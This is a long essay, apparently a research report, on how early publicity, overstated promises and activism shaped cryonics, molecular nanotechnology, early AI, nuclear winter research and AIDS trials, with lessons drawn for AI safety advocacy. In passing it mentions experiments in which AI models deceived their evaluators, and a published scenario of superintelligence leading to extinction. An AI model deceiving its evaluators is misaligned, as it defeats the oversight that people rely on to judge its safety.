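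Peter Mazur, one of the society's directors, explained the board's fears in a letter to its lawyer the following year. He thought that cryonics had no scientific validity, but he also worried that associating with "body-freezers" would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away. He mentioned the press attention and the fees that cryonicists charged. He was not much concerned about people who supported cryonics privately but otherwise behaved like ordinary cryobiologists. Like Leicht in AI policy, Mazur was worried about an association effect, which the society tried to prevent by keeping cryobiologists and cryonicists visibly apart.

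### Why cryobiologists turned against cryonics

The dates suggest that publicity alone did not turn cryobiologists against cryonics. Ettinger's book appeared in 1964, and Rowe was still helping cryonicists in 1968. By then cryonicists had moved from writing about freezing people to freezing them, and several cryobiologists told them that the quarrel would end if they stopped and paid for basic research instead. Cryonicists were also selling a service, which TORCH's *The stakes of deathlessness* prices at $80,000 to $200,000 at Alcor. The society's drafts objected specifically to taking money on an implied promise of revival.

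A scandal had made that promise look worse. In 1979, nine abandoned and decomposed bodies were found in a crypt in Chatsworth, California, where a cryonics society was supposed to be keeping them frozen. Shoffstall (2016), in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality*, calls this the most significant event in the history of cryonics. The cryobiology society's board drafted its accusation of near-fraud two years later. Darwin's article blames the cryobiologists but never mentions Chatsworth, which is an important omission. Shoffstall is an outsider to cryonics, but he relied partly on Darwin's private archive, so his academic history is not fully independent of cryonicists either.

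Publicity did make the hostility worse. In June 1981 Darwin showed slides of cryonics procedures to about 15 people at the society's annual meeting. A sympathetic cryobiologist told him that this had prompted the formal ban, because officers were alarmed at what would have happened if a reporter had been there. David Pegg, who studied the freezing of organs, later complained that the press ignored his serious work in favour of "macabre lunacy". But some cryobiologists also objected on moral grounds. Meryman wrote in 1978 that he found the goal of freezing human beings deeply disturbing, an objection that quieter promotion would not have removed.

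The society eventually softened its rule on cryonics without changing its view of the science. Cryonics (2018), Alcor's magazine, welcomed new bylaws that no longer mentioned freezing the dead, though the governors could still expel anyone who misrepresented cryobiology. A new position statement in September 2018 described cryonics as "speculation or hope, not science" and said that nobody yet knew how to revive a whole mammal after such preservation.

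### Drexler and the fear of self-replicating machines

Cryonicists needed a way to repair the damage that freezing does. When Darwin told cryobiologists in 1985 that future engineers might do it at the molecular level, one of them shouted that this was "pure science fiction". A year later, Eric Drexler described such engineering at length in his popular book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would position reactive molecules with atomic precision and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He promised clean manufacturing and very long lives, and warned that self-replicating machines could threaten life on Earth. According to MIT Technology Review, the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi had coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, but Drexler made it famous.

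The charge that publicity came before research only partly fits Drexler. He published a paper on the idea in a scientific journal in 1981, five years before the book. But his full technical case, *Nanosystems*, did not appear until 1992, when the public argument was well under way. Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990) had debated the chemistry in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* also describes a 1992 hearing at which Drexler testified before an enthusiastic Al Gore, then a senator and within days the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

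President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main federal programme, in 2000. Muehlhauser credits George W. Bush with creating it in 2003, but that was the year Congress passed a separate law, the Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The earlier date matters because it means the government had committed itself to nanotechnology before the best-known attack on Drexler.

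That attack came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon and had pressed for a national research programme. Alarm about nanotechnology was growing. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about it in *Wired* in April 2000, and Michael Crichton published a thriller on the subject in 2002. Smalley believed such fears threatened public support for the whole field, and in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible.

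### The exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*

Drexler answered in an open letter, and in December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published four letters between the two men. Baum (2003) introduced them in *Nanotechnology*. Smalley had argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need many "fingers" to control the atoms around each reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position to react, much as enzymes do.

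Smalley responded to the comparison by writing that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or crystals of silicon. If Drexler meant to do similar chemistry without water, Smalley argued, he was relying on chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning devices, and that precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his final reply, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler had never convincingly shown that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

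The argument about fingers was weak because it applied to a design Drexler had not proposed. The argument about the short list was better because Drexler needed many reliable reactions and had only calculations to support them. An experiment could have tested particular reactions, but neither man described one that would settle the question. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review.

Smalley ended by describing 30 essays he had read by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating machines were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he urged other chemists to join him in reassuring the children.

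Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazine helped shape the scientific dispute it reported. They call such publications "para-scientific media", which are closely tied to scientific journals but also seek other readers. Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to influence what counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it. Its journalists also used them to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions that would attract an audience. This left no obvious side for a chemist who thought that a few of Drexler's reactions might work but that a self-replicating factory would not.

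Other outlets reinforced the division. Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute, announced in *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge* that Smalley had failed to defend national policy. A journalist's blog post, *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003), presented the exchange partly as a contest over pride and reputation. The format probably favoured Smalley, who had a Nobel prize and the last word in a chemists' magazine. Kaplan and Radin conclude that such coverage influenced policy and research agendas, but one important decision seems to have come before the exchange.

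### The study that Congress dropped

A version of the 2003 bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for his programme, was technically feasible. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported in 2004 that the final version required only a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for mainstream nanotechnology companies, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president publicly mocked people who complained.

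House members were discussing the bill on 20 November 2003, before the magazine published the exchange on 1 December. The exchange therefore probably did not cause the deletion, although Smalley's earlier attacks may have encouraged it. The trade group's lobbying is a more direct explanation. That lobbying was boundary-work by businesspeople, who had a commercial reason to separate their products from talk of runaway machines.

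Drexler's programme clearly lost out. Jones (2011), a physicist who took part in these debates, notes in the personal account *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that other researchers have mostly not examined the details of Drexler's technical work. Some popular histories of nanotechnology leave Drexler out, which Jones considers a serious mistake.

Mainstream nanoscience prospered. The New Atlantis expected annual federal spending on the field to pass $1 billion for the first time in 2008, and argued that the government would never have invested so much without Drexler's vision. Jones gives Drexler less credit. Semiconductor physics, surface science and the chemistry of small particles were all well established before politicians took up nanotechnology, and researchers in those fields had a strong incentive to adopt the new label once it brought funding.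 Businesses and officials also wanted the next big technology and feared falling behind China.

Drexler's publicity could still have helped to win support for the programme, even if it did not create the science. During the House debate, one congressman spoke of moving into "an age of self-replication", an idea much closer to Drexler's book than to Smalley's work on carbon molecules. Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. Mainstream researchers thus benefited from the excitement while rejecting the dangers Drexler had described.

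It is harder to say whether cryonics harmed cryobiology. Mazur feared for colleagues' careers, but Darwin's article records no cryobiologist who lost a job or a grant because the public confused the two fields. Darwin claims that cryobiologists harmed themselves by turning away donors and enthusiastic young researchers, but he has no figures to support this. If his stories are true, scientists with ties to both groups, such as Karow, were the most clearly harmed.

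### Muehlhauser's suspected causes

Muehlhauser suspected that three things had held both fields back:

- **Popular media first.** Established scientists resented seeing unproven ideas receive more attention than their own work, and some wrongly assumed that the attention had brought in a lot of money.
- **Dismissiveness.** Promoters belittled the scientists from whom they would need recruits and grants.
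- **Boundary-work in return.** Those scientists then shut the promoters out.

He was very uncertain whether any of this had changed the outcome, and thought doubts about the central claims might explain the slow growth entirely.

His caution was justified, because he studied these cases only briefly and relied on a cryonicist's account for his examples of what cryobiologists had done. He also had only two fields, both with the same poor outcome, so he could not tell which of their shared features had caused it. Dismissiveness toward critics is a poor explanation for the outcome in cryonics if Darwin is right that cryonicists answered their critics mildly until the mid-1970s and became aggressive only later. Darwin is a cryonicist himself, however, so he is not a neutral judge of how they behaved.

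Muehlhauser's study also includes a movement that reached the public early and still succeeded. *Reader's Digest* published a shortened version of Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in 1945, long before free-market economics became dominant around 1980. But Hayek and his allies also spent decades cultivating academics, and their ideas appealed to rich donors. Popular writing may therefore do little harm to a field that is also building support among academics.

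The technical explanation is strong for cryonics. Even *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), which asks whether future technology could repair frozen tissue, accepts that existing medicine cannot reverse the damage freezing does. But governments sometimes fund projects despite doubts about their feasibility. Darwin pointed out that the world had spent $20 billion on fusion power in 40 years without knowing whether it would ever be practical, and that the United States had spent $6 billion a year on a missile shield that many qualified scientists opposed. Unlike cryonics, these projects offered governments energy or military advantage.

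Molecular electronics is a closer comparison for Drexler. Its researchers wanted to build circuits out of single molecules, and Jones says they had a long history of promising too much. Yet they played a major part in academic nanotechnology while Drexler stayed outside it, probably in part because they had experiments to do. Jones suggests that *Engines of Creation*, by contrast, had few details that a laboratory could base a research programme on.

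Established scientists may therefore have cared less about whether the final goal was achievable than whether they could do useful work on the next step. This explains more than publicity does, but boundary-work is still relevant. Lobbyists had a proper feasibility study removed, and that study might have identified experiments worth funding.

### Whether AI safety meets the same conditions

In 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, AI safety looked much like nanotechnology in 1986. A popular book had made the subject famous, but the machines it warned about did not exist. By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, researchers could look for deception in working models. Campaigners are now publicising a field that has experiments and results, which neither Ettinger nor Drexler could do when their books appeared.

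The research has this advantage more than the campaign's main claim does. Other scientists can repeat a test in which a model deceived its evaluators, but they cannot test in the same way whether superintelligence will kill everyone. Pegg's draft of the 1982 statement said that cryonicists had "no adequate experimental basis" for expecting revival, and a sceptic could say much the same of a confident prediction of extinction. Researchers with sound evidence could still face this objection if colleagues see that prediction as their field's main claim.

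Dismissiveness is less of a problem in AI than it was for Drexler, who, according to Jones, was never socialised into the relevant scientific communities. Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from eminent scientists such as Hinton. But some campaigners are hostile to safety researchers. A member of Stop AI, for example, abused the audience at an effective altruism conference. Such hostility could help outsiders see that researchers and protesters are separate groups, but it could also make researchers less willing to work with campaigners.

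AI researchers would also find it harder to exclude anyone than cryobiologists did. A society of about 400 people ran the cryobiologists' main journal and could put pressure on an important supplier. Safety researchers can work for AI companies or take money from private donors, so a hostile professional society could not easily stop their research. AI companies have more power over safety researchers because they control access to the most capable models, as the manufacturer controlled access to storage vessels. They could deny access to outside researchers they associated with protesters.

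AI companies also have a motive similar to the NanoBusiness Alliance's. They benefit when investors and politicians expect AI to transform the economy, and may lose if the same people expect it to cause a catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect because some leaders of AI companies have endorsed warnings about extinction. But a company could still promote the benefits and dismiss the warnings as science fiction, as the nanotechnology industry did.

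Which history applies to safety researchers depends on whom other scientists blame for the alarm. If they blame the safety field, its researchers are in Drexler's position and could lose support while the rest of AI research continues to grow. If they blame only the campaigners, safety researchers are in the position of the cryobiologists, who do not seem to have lost much. In that case, Karow's experience suggests that people who both campaign and do safety research, such as Joseph Miller of PauseAI's British branch, would be most at risk, because colleagues who want to keep the two groups separate would have the most reason to shun them.

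## Overstated promises and warnings, and what followed for research

Nobody could test the main claims of Ettinger and Drexler when they made them. A publicist who names a date or an event takes a bigger risk, because people can later check whether the claim was right. Early AI researchers took that risk when they promised thinking machines within a generation, as did the astronomer Carl Sagan when he warned that burning oil wells could ruin harvests in Asia. The results also affected other scientists in both fields.

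### How promises become requirements

The sociology of expectations is the study of how talk about the future affects science in the present. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose studying how people use forecasts to raise money and coordinate work, leaving aside whether the forecasts will come true.

Promises matter most before there is anything to sell. By promising a cure, a laboratory can hire people, find partners and win grants. *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how funders then turn the promise into requirements and projects. They judge the laboratory by those requirements. Scientists who won a grant by promising a translating machine are then considered to have failed if they don't produce one, even if they learned a great deal about grammar.

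Pierre-Benoît Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility. It gains legitimacy by addressing an urgent problem that many people recognise. Its credibility depends on the record and connections of whoever makes it, and above all on support from the specialists closest to the subject. Joly distinguishes broad promises, such as the claim that biotechnology will transform medicine, from narrow ones about a particular treatment. Nobody can really test the broad promises, but the failure of a narrow one can damage them. When gene therapy disappointed, for example, public authorities began to doubt biotechnology as a whole.

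Brown and Michael studied this kind of disappointment in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s, new genetic techniques seemed about to stop the human body from rejecting pig organs, and one British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. But rejection turned out to have several causes, and the trials did not go ahead. A decade later, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons and regulators, who considered their old hopes naive. One kidney surgeon admitted that many in the field had not realised how long the work would take.

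The interviewees disagreed about whether stem cells, the next field to raise high hopes, would run into the same problems. A surgeon thought stem cells would meet fewer obstacles because putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural. A biotechnology researcher expected them to hit "the same brick walls", since scientists in every new field had to exaggerate to get money. One field's failure therefore discredits the next only if people accept that the two are alike. There were few interviews, so they show how people reason about past failures but not how common each view is.

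Scientists who worked closely with the technology tended to be more cautious than the people who hoped to use it. Brown and Michael connect this to a pattern the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described, in which people who rely on knowledge are more certain of it than the people who produce it and know its weaknesses. Campaigners rely on safety research in this way. They may state its findings more confidently than the researchers would, and the researchers could then be judged on claims they never made.

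### Does disappointment pass?

Many people in the technology industry expect disappointment with a new technology to be temporary. The best-known version of this idea is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced in 1995. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then drop into a "trough of disillusionment", where, according to Gartner, excitement fades and early adopters report poor performance and low returns. Expectations then recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. If every field followed this curve, exaggeration would set researchers back for only a few years.

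Most technologies do not follow the hype cycle. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) traced technologies through Gartner's records and estimated that perhaps a fifth went through the whole cycle. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover. If the fifth that completed the cycle are the same technologies as the 40% that recovered, only about half (0.2/0.4) fell into the trough. Cloud computing, for instance, became widespread without a bust. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) also searched Gartner's databases and found results that did not match the cycle.

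Neither test is very strong, since Gartner's analysts use their own judgement to place each technology on the curve. Brown and Michael also point out that, with models of this kind, people treat high hopes as a sign that a technology is young and then use its youth to explain the high hopes. The figures describe products, not research fields, and a field can outlive a failed product. Still, the figures give no reason to assume that a discredited field will recover.

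### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

AI research recovered more than once, but only after long periods with little funding. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College, where they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation.

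Machine translation was the first area to suffer. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that useful machine translation might exist in five years, perhaps three. American agencies that wanted to read Soviet science spent about $20 million on the research over the next decade.

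In 1964 those agencies asked for an independent review, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The committee saw no prospect of a useful system soon. The United States largely stopped funding the work for more than a decade.

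ALPAC's unfavorable verdict probably had more to do with the machines' cost and quality than with Dostert's promise. The machines would have done badly on both even if their makers had been modest. The committee also found that the government had no shortage of translators, so even a fairly good machine would have met no urgent need. But the promise did affect what the committee measured, because researchers had promoted the work as a replacement for translators and the committee judged it as one. ALPAC saw more value in basic research on language and in tools to help human translators, which the field could have offered from the start.

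### The Lighthill report

British AI researchers had a similar experience a few years later. In 1971 Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, approached James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, about reviewing the field. McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding on funding requests. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his report as the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. He later claimed payment for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

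In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of automation in industry and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain and mind, but he saw little value in the work meant to connect the two, which was mostly building robots. He blamed some of the failures in AI research on the "combinatorial explosion". A program that solves a puzzle by trying every sequence of moves has to check many times more sequences with each extra move, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones.

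Lighthill also wrote that high hopes from the 1950s had come to little, and that inflated public predictions had embarrassed most of the people in the field. Safety researchers have a similar fear of being discredited by claims that go further than their own. James Howe, who later led AI at Edinburgh, recalled that the report made British academics and funders lose confidence in the subject for almost a decade.

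But the council had its own reasons for wanting a critical report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that the council was worried about costs. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses the archives to show that the council steered Lighthill before he began his supposedly independent report. Agar also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems. He would have disliked a field whose stated aim was to build a general intelligence, even if nobody had promised one by 1980.

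Publicity caused some trouble at Edinburgh, the centre of British AI. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who found that other departments resented the AI group's "surfeit of publicity", its concentration of talent and its light teaching load. Lighthill blamed personal conflict. He claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish because Donald Michie, the group's best-known leader, had "moved to the sidelines". Michie had spent years attacking the report as hasty and unqualified, so neither man was neutral.

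Japan announced a large programme to build intelligent computers, and in 1983 the British government responded with the Alvey programme, which put about £350 million into computing research, including AI. Funding thus returned for reasons that had little to do with AI's reputation.

### Cuts in the United States and the end of expert systems

American AI research depended on funding from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department to research with a direct military use. The amendment grew out of the politics of the Vietnam War and covered all of science, so it would have applied to AI researchers even if they had made more modest claims.

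ARPA's speech recognition programme shows that keeping a promise did not always secure further funding. In 1971 the agency set a five-year goal of building systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the main targets in 1976, though people argued about how realistic the test had been. ARPA still declined to fund the next stage.

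The later collapse was more clearly a result of overselling. In the early 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. One, XCON, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars. Other firms hurried to copy this success. Minsky and a colleague, Roger Schank, warned at a conference in 1984 that the enthusiasm would end in an "AI winter". The systems proved expensive to update and failed on cases their rules did not cover. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, partly because ordinary workstations could by then do the same job more cheaply. Defence funding for AI shrank at about the same time.

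Some computer scientists then avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because, The New York Times reported in 2005, they feared looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". Many worked on the same problems under labels such as machine learning. Researchers who felt that campaigners had discredited the name "AI safety" could also relabel their work, though they would lose any benefit the name still had.

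None of these cases isolates the effect of hype. That would require two fields with the same funder and equally poor results, only one of which had made great promises, and AI's history contains no such pair. Simon's career is the strongest evidence that exaggeration alone does little harm. His ten-year deadline for a computer to become chess champion passed in 1967, yet he won the Turing Award in 1975 and the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. A failed promise seems to hurt most when a funder already has other reasons to save money, because it makes the cut easy to defend.

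### Nuclear winter

Everyone hopes a warning, unlike a promise, will turn out to be wrong. Nuclear winter is the closest precedent for AI because scientists warned of a catastrophe that no experiment could safely produce.

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that the fires after a nuclear war could fill the air with smoke and block sunlight. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then estimated the effect on temperature. They reported in *Science* on 23 December 1983 that a war of several thousand megatons could lower temperatures far inland to between −15°C and −25°C, even in summer.

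Sagan had already described the theory to the public on 30 October, nearly eight weeks before the paper came out, in *Parade*, a magazine that millions of Americans received with their Sunday newspaper. Critics accused him of putting politics before science. The charge was partly unfair, because about 100 scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting that April. But *Parade* readers could not see the calculations, which Sagan was using to argue for deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

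The model behind the paper treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to keep the land warm. The paper acknowledged this limitation. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model with much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the first apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They still expected a war to disrupt harvests badly enough to threaten people far from the fighting. Turco's team also lowered its estimates in 1990 but still thought severe climate damage was likely.

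In January 1991, as Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan and Turco warned that the smoke could rise high enough to spread across South Asia and damage its harvests. Sagan repeated the warning on the television programme *Nightline*, where the physicist Fred Singer replied that the smoke would stay low and soon wash out in the rain. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells, some of which burned until November. The air beneath the smoke cooled by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere, and the predicted damage in Asia did not occur. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

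The 1991 Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, since scattered wells in a desert do not behave like a burning city. But Sagan had publicly linked the two, and his critics could now point to an outcome that anyone could understand, whereas following the 1986 revisions had required readers to compare climate models.

Research on nuclear winter had almost stopped by the early 1990s. The failed forecast may have contributed, but the decline had begun earlier, and fear of nuclear war faded when the Soviet Union collapsed in the same year as the fires. In 2007 Toon and Alan Robock returned to the subject with modern climate models and found that smoke from a large war could stay in the upper atmosphere for years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed their estimates for a smaller, regional war. This was an ordinary scientific disagreement, mainly about how much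 smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

The publicity had also helped the science. Sagan's articles put pressure on governments to find out whether he was right. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the nuclear winter theory within about a year, and an international project brought in about 300 scientists. The milder estimates came partly from this extra work.

Sagan publicized nuclear winter, and if the theory damaged anyone's personal credibility, it damaged his more than his co-authors'. The co-authors do not appear to have suffered. The American Physical Society gave the whole team an award in 1985, Turco won a MacArthur fellowship a year later, and Toon had a distinguished career in atmospheric science. The effect on Sagan is less clear. Members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him in 1992, but many scientists had disliked his fame since his television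 series *Cosmos*, and Harvard had refused him tenure in the 1960s. The Academy gave him its medal for public service in 1994.

### Crying wolf about AI

The clearest failures in these histories were public predictions, tied to a date or an event, that non-specialists could see were wrong. Machine translation did not arrive in five years, and Asia's crops did not fail. Simon's career shows that a failed prediction need not do harm, but it gives opponents and reluctant funders something simple to quote.

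In 2023 some people who worked on existential risk began to worry that the year's warnings had succeeded too early. If AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away, then by 2028 people would have seen many useful products and some ordinary harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had risked some of their reputation on it would be embarrassed and harder to persuade a second time, perhaps just as the real danger approached. Those who raised this worry advised advocates to say plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and to work with researchers who study present harms, since those researchers might by then appear to have been right.

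Some people argued that AI would be so impressive by the early 2030s that nobody would laugh at those who had taken it seriously. Others replied that if AI was impressive and seemed harmless, the warnings would look foolish, because people who enjoyed using it every day would conclude that the doomsayers had tried to stop something good.

Events since then have settled only the part of this dispute about speed. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (expert forecasters with strong records) and the general public were furthest off. AI specialists were closer but still expected progress to be too slow, and only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach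 a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, and models had reached 94% by September.

Advocates who said in 2023 that AI would advance quickly now have a good record on that prediction. Joly's account suggests that this should help their credibility, because people judge a new claim partly by the speaker's past ones. But revenue and test scores show only that AI is useful and capable, so an advocate could be right about fast progress and still be wrong that AI will escape control or kill people. Fast progress also increases the risk that advocates will seem to have cried wolf, because each stronger model released without a disaster makes their warnings look like another false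 alarm. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and companies have since released many such systems.

When AI shares fell in autumn 2026, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, returns on spending and delays to data centres. They could be right about all of these while the models continue to improve, so the fall is not evidence that AI has stalled. Investors in Victorian railways lost fortunes, as *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* recalls, but the companies still built the lines. That article followed an earlier fall, when AI shares had dropped 10% in a month and about 5% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services. Anyone who took that fall as a sign that AI had stopped improving would have been wrong. Even so, people who hear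 "AI bubble" on the news may decide that the warnings about AI risk were part of the bubble.

The higher the probability someone gives to extinction within ten years, the more a safe decade should count against their credibility. Suppose an audience is equally inclined to believe a researcher who puts the chance at 10% and a sceptic who puts it at 1%. If ten years pass safely, the researcher had given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99%. The audience should then give the researcher's estimate a weight of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or 48%, barely down from 50%. For an advocate who had put the chance at 95%, compared with the same sceptic, the weight would fall from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.99), or about 5%.

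Real audiences may be less forgiving, since they tend to remember that someone predicted extinction and forget the probability they gave. They may also ignore the conditions attached to a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die *if* someone builds superintelligence, so a safe decade without it would not count against them. But if a company announces that it has built superintelligence and humanity survives, many people will think the forecast has failed, even if Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the company's definition.

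Other advocates have named dates. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes superintelligence by the end of 2027 and, in one of its two endings, human extinction in 2030. They presented it as one plausible course of events and stressed their uncertainty about the timing, but the year is in the title. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, opponents will have a failed forecast as easy to explain as Dostert's.

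Leaving out dates also makes a warning less urgent. Joly notes that people who make promises usually insist on urgency because it brings in resources, and the same applies to warnings. A politician can easily postpone action on a danger that might arrive in three years or in thirty. Advocates who believe the danger is close also have an honest reason to say so. They could give a range of years with probabilities and say in advance what would change their minds, which would at least help people tell an honest error from a false alarm.

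Warnings about AI, like those about nuclear winter, are hard to prove right if people heed them. If governments had responded to Sagan by avoiding nuclear war, nobody would have seen the darkness he described, and his critics could still have called him an alarmist. If campaigners win strict controls on AI and no disaster follows, sceptics could say there was never any danger. Safety researchers can partly avoid this problem because other scientists can check their findings about existing models without waiting for a catastrophe.

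## Research fields that activists helped to build

Campaigners helped to build or reform the research in at least two fields. The AIDS activists of the 1980s were mostly outsiders who pushed their way into medical science. The campaigners behind genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and other agents damage genes, were established scientists who organised their colleagues. Anyone who studied only cryonics, molecular nanotechnology and early AI would probably conclude that publicity is bad for research, because all three ran into trouble.

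### How AIDS activists won a hearing

In the mid-1980s, Americans with AIDS had no good treatment. Activists set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven drugs and demanded that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve experimental ones faster. By the end of the decade, they had realised that faster approval was little use if few drugs were ready for it, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials.

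The main account of what followed is *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), for which the sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed activists, researchers and officials. He admits to "strong sympathies" with the activists but also records their quarrels and mistakes.

Protest got AIDS activists noticed. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and a similar crowd gathered at the NIH in 1990. When Harvard Medical School began its autumn term in 1988, members of ACT UP arrived in chains and poured fake blood on the pavement. They also gave students a mock course outline in which they asked whether people in Harvard's trials were genuine volunteers. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) argues that demonstrations made officials pay attention but could not convey a detailed criticism of how to run a trial. Activists needed other ways to make researchers believe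 them.

The AIDS activists in ACT UP began by learning the science. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for the group's members. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute responsible for the AIDS drug trials, said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists.

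Researchers also needed patients' cooperation, because a trial fails if too few patients enrol or if those who do enrol ignore its rules. Activists persuaded researchers that they spoke for the patients, which gave those researchers good reason to negotiate. The claim was only partly true. One former activist told Epstein that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists.

The activists' arguments were often both moral and technical. Early trials mostly enrolled middle-class white men. Activists said it was unfair to deny everyone else a chance at experimental drugs. They also said that results from such a narrow group might not hold for other patients, an objection that even researchers who cared only about the data had to answer.

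AIDS activists joined a dispute about trial design that doctors were already having. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which study similar patients under strict conditions to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the untidiness of ordinary medical practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, reported the distinction to his readers. Activists argued that strict rules were ruining the data. Patients lied about their medical history to get into trials, or secretly took other drugs once enrolled. Terry Sutton, who was in danger of going blind from an infection, could not join one trial because he had already taken a different drug for the infection. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial. Some statisticians and many community doctors already preferred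 pragmatic trials, so the activists had allies with credentials.

### What changed in AIDS research, and the costs

Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients to AIDS trials and to let them take other medicines. Activists gained full votes on the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, where they helped decide which studies to fund. They also joined FDA advisory meetings, hospital ethics boards and drug companies' advisory boards. Their campaigning helped widen the definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women. *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says they influenced both the research and the ethical and legal rules around it.

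Epstein does not show that these changes produced better treatments sooner. Pragmatic trials need more patients to detect the same effect, because patients who differ more give more variable results. Some leading activists came to appreciate this. As hope of a quick cure faded and doctors argued over whether the existing drugs worked, these activists moved back towards fastidious trials because they wanted firm data.

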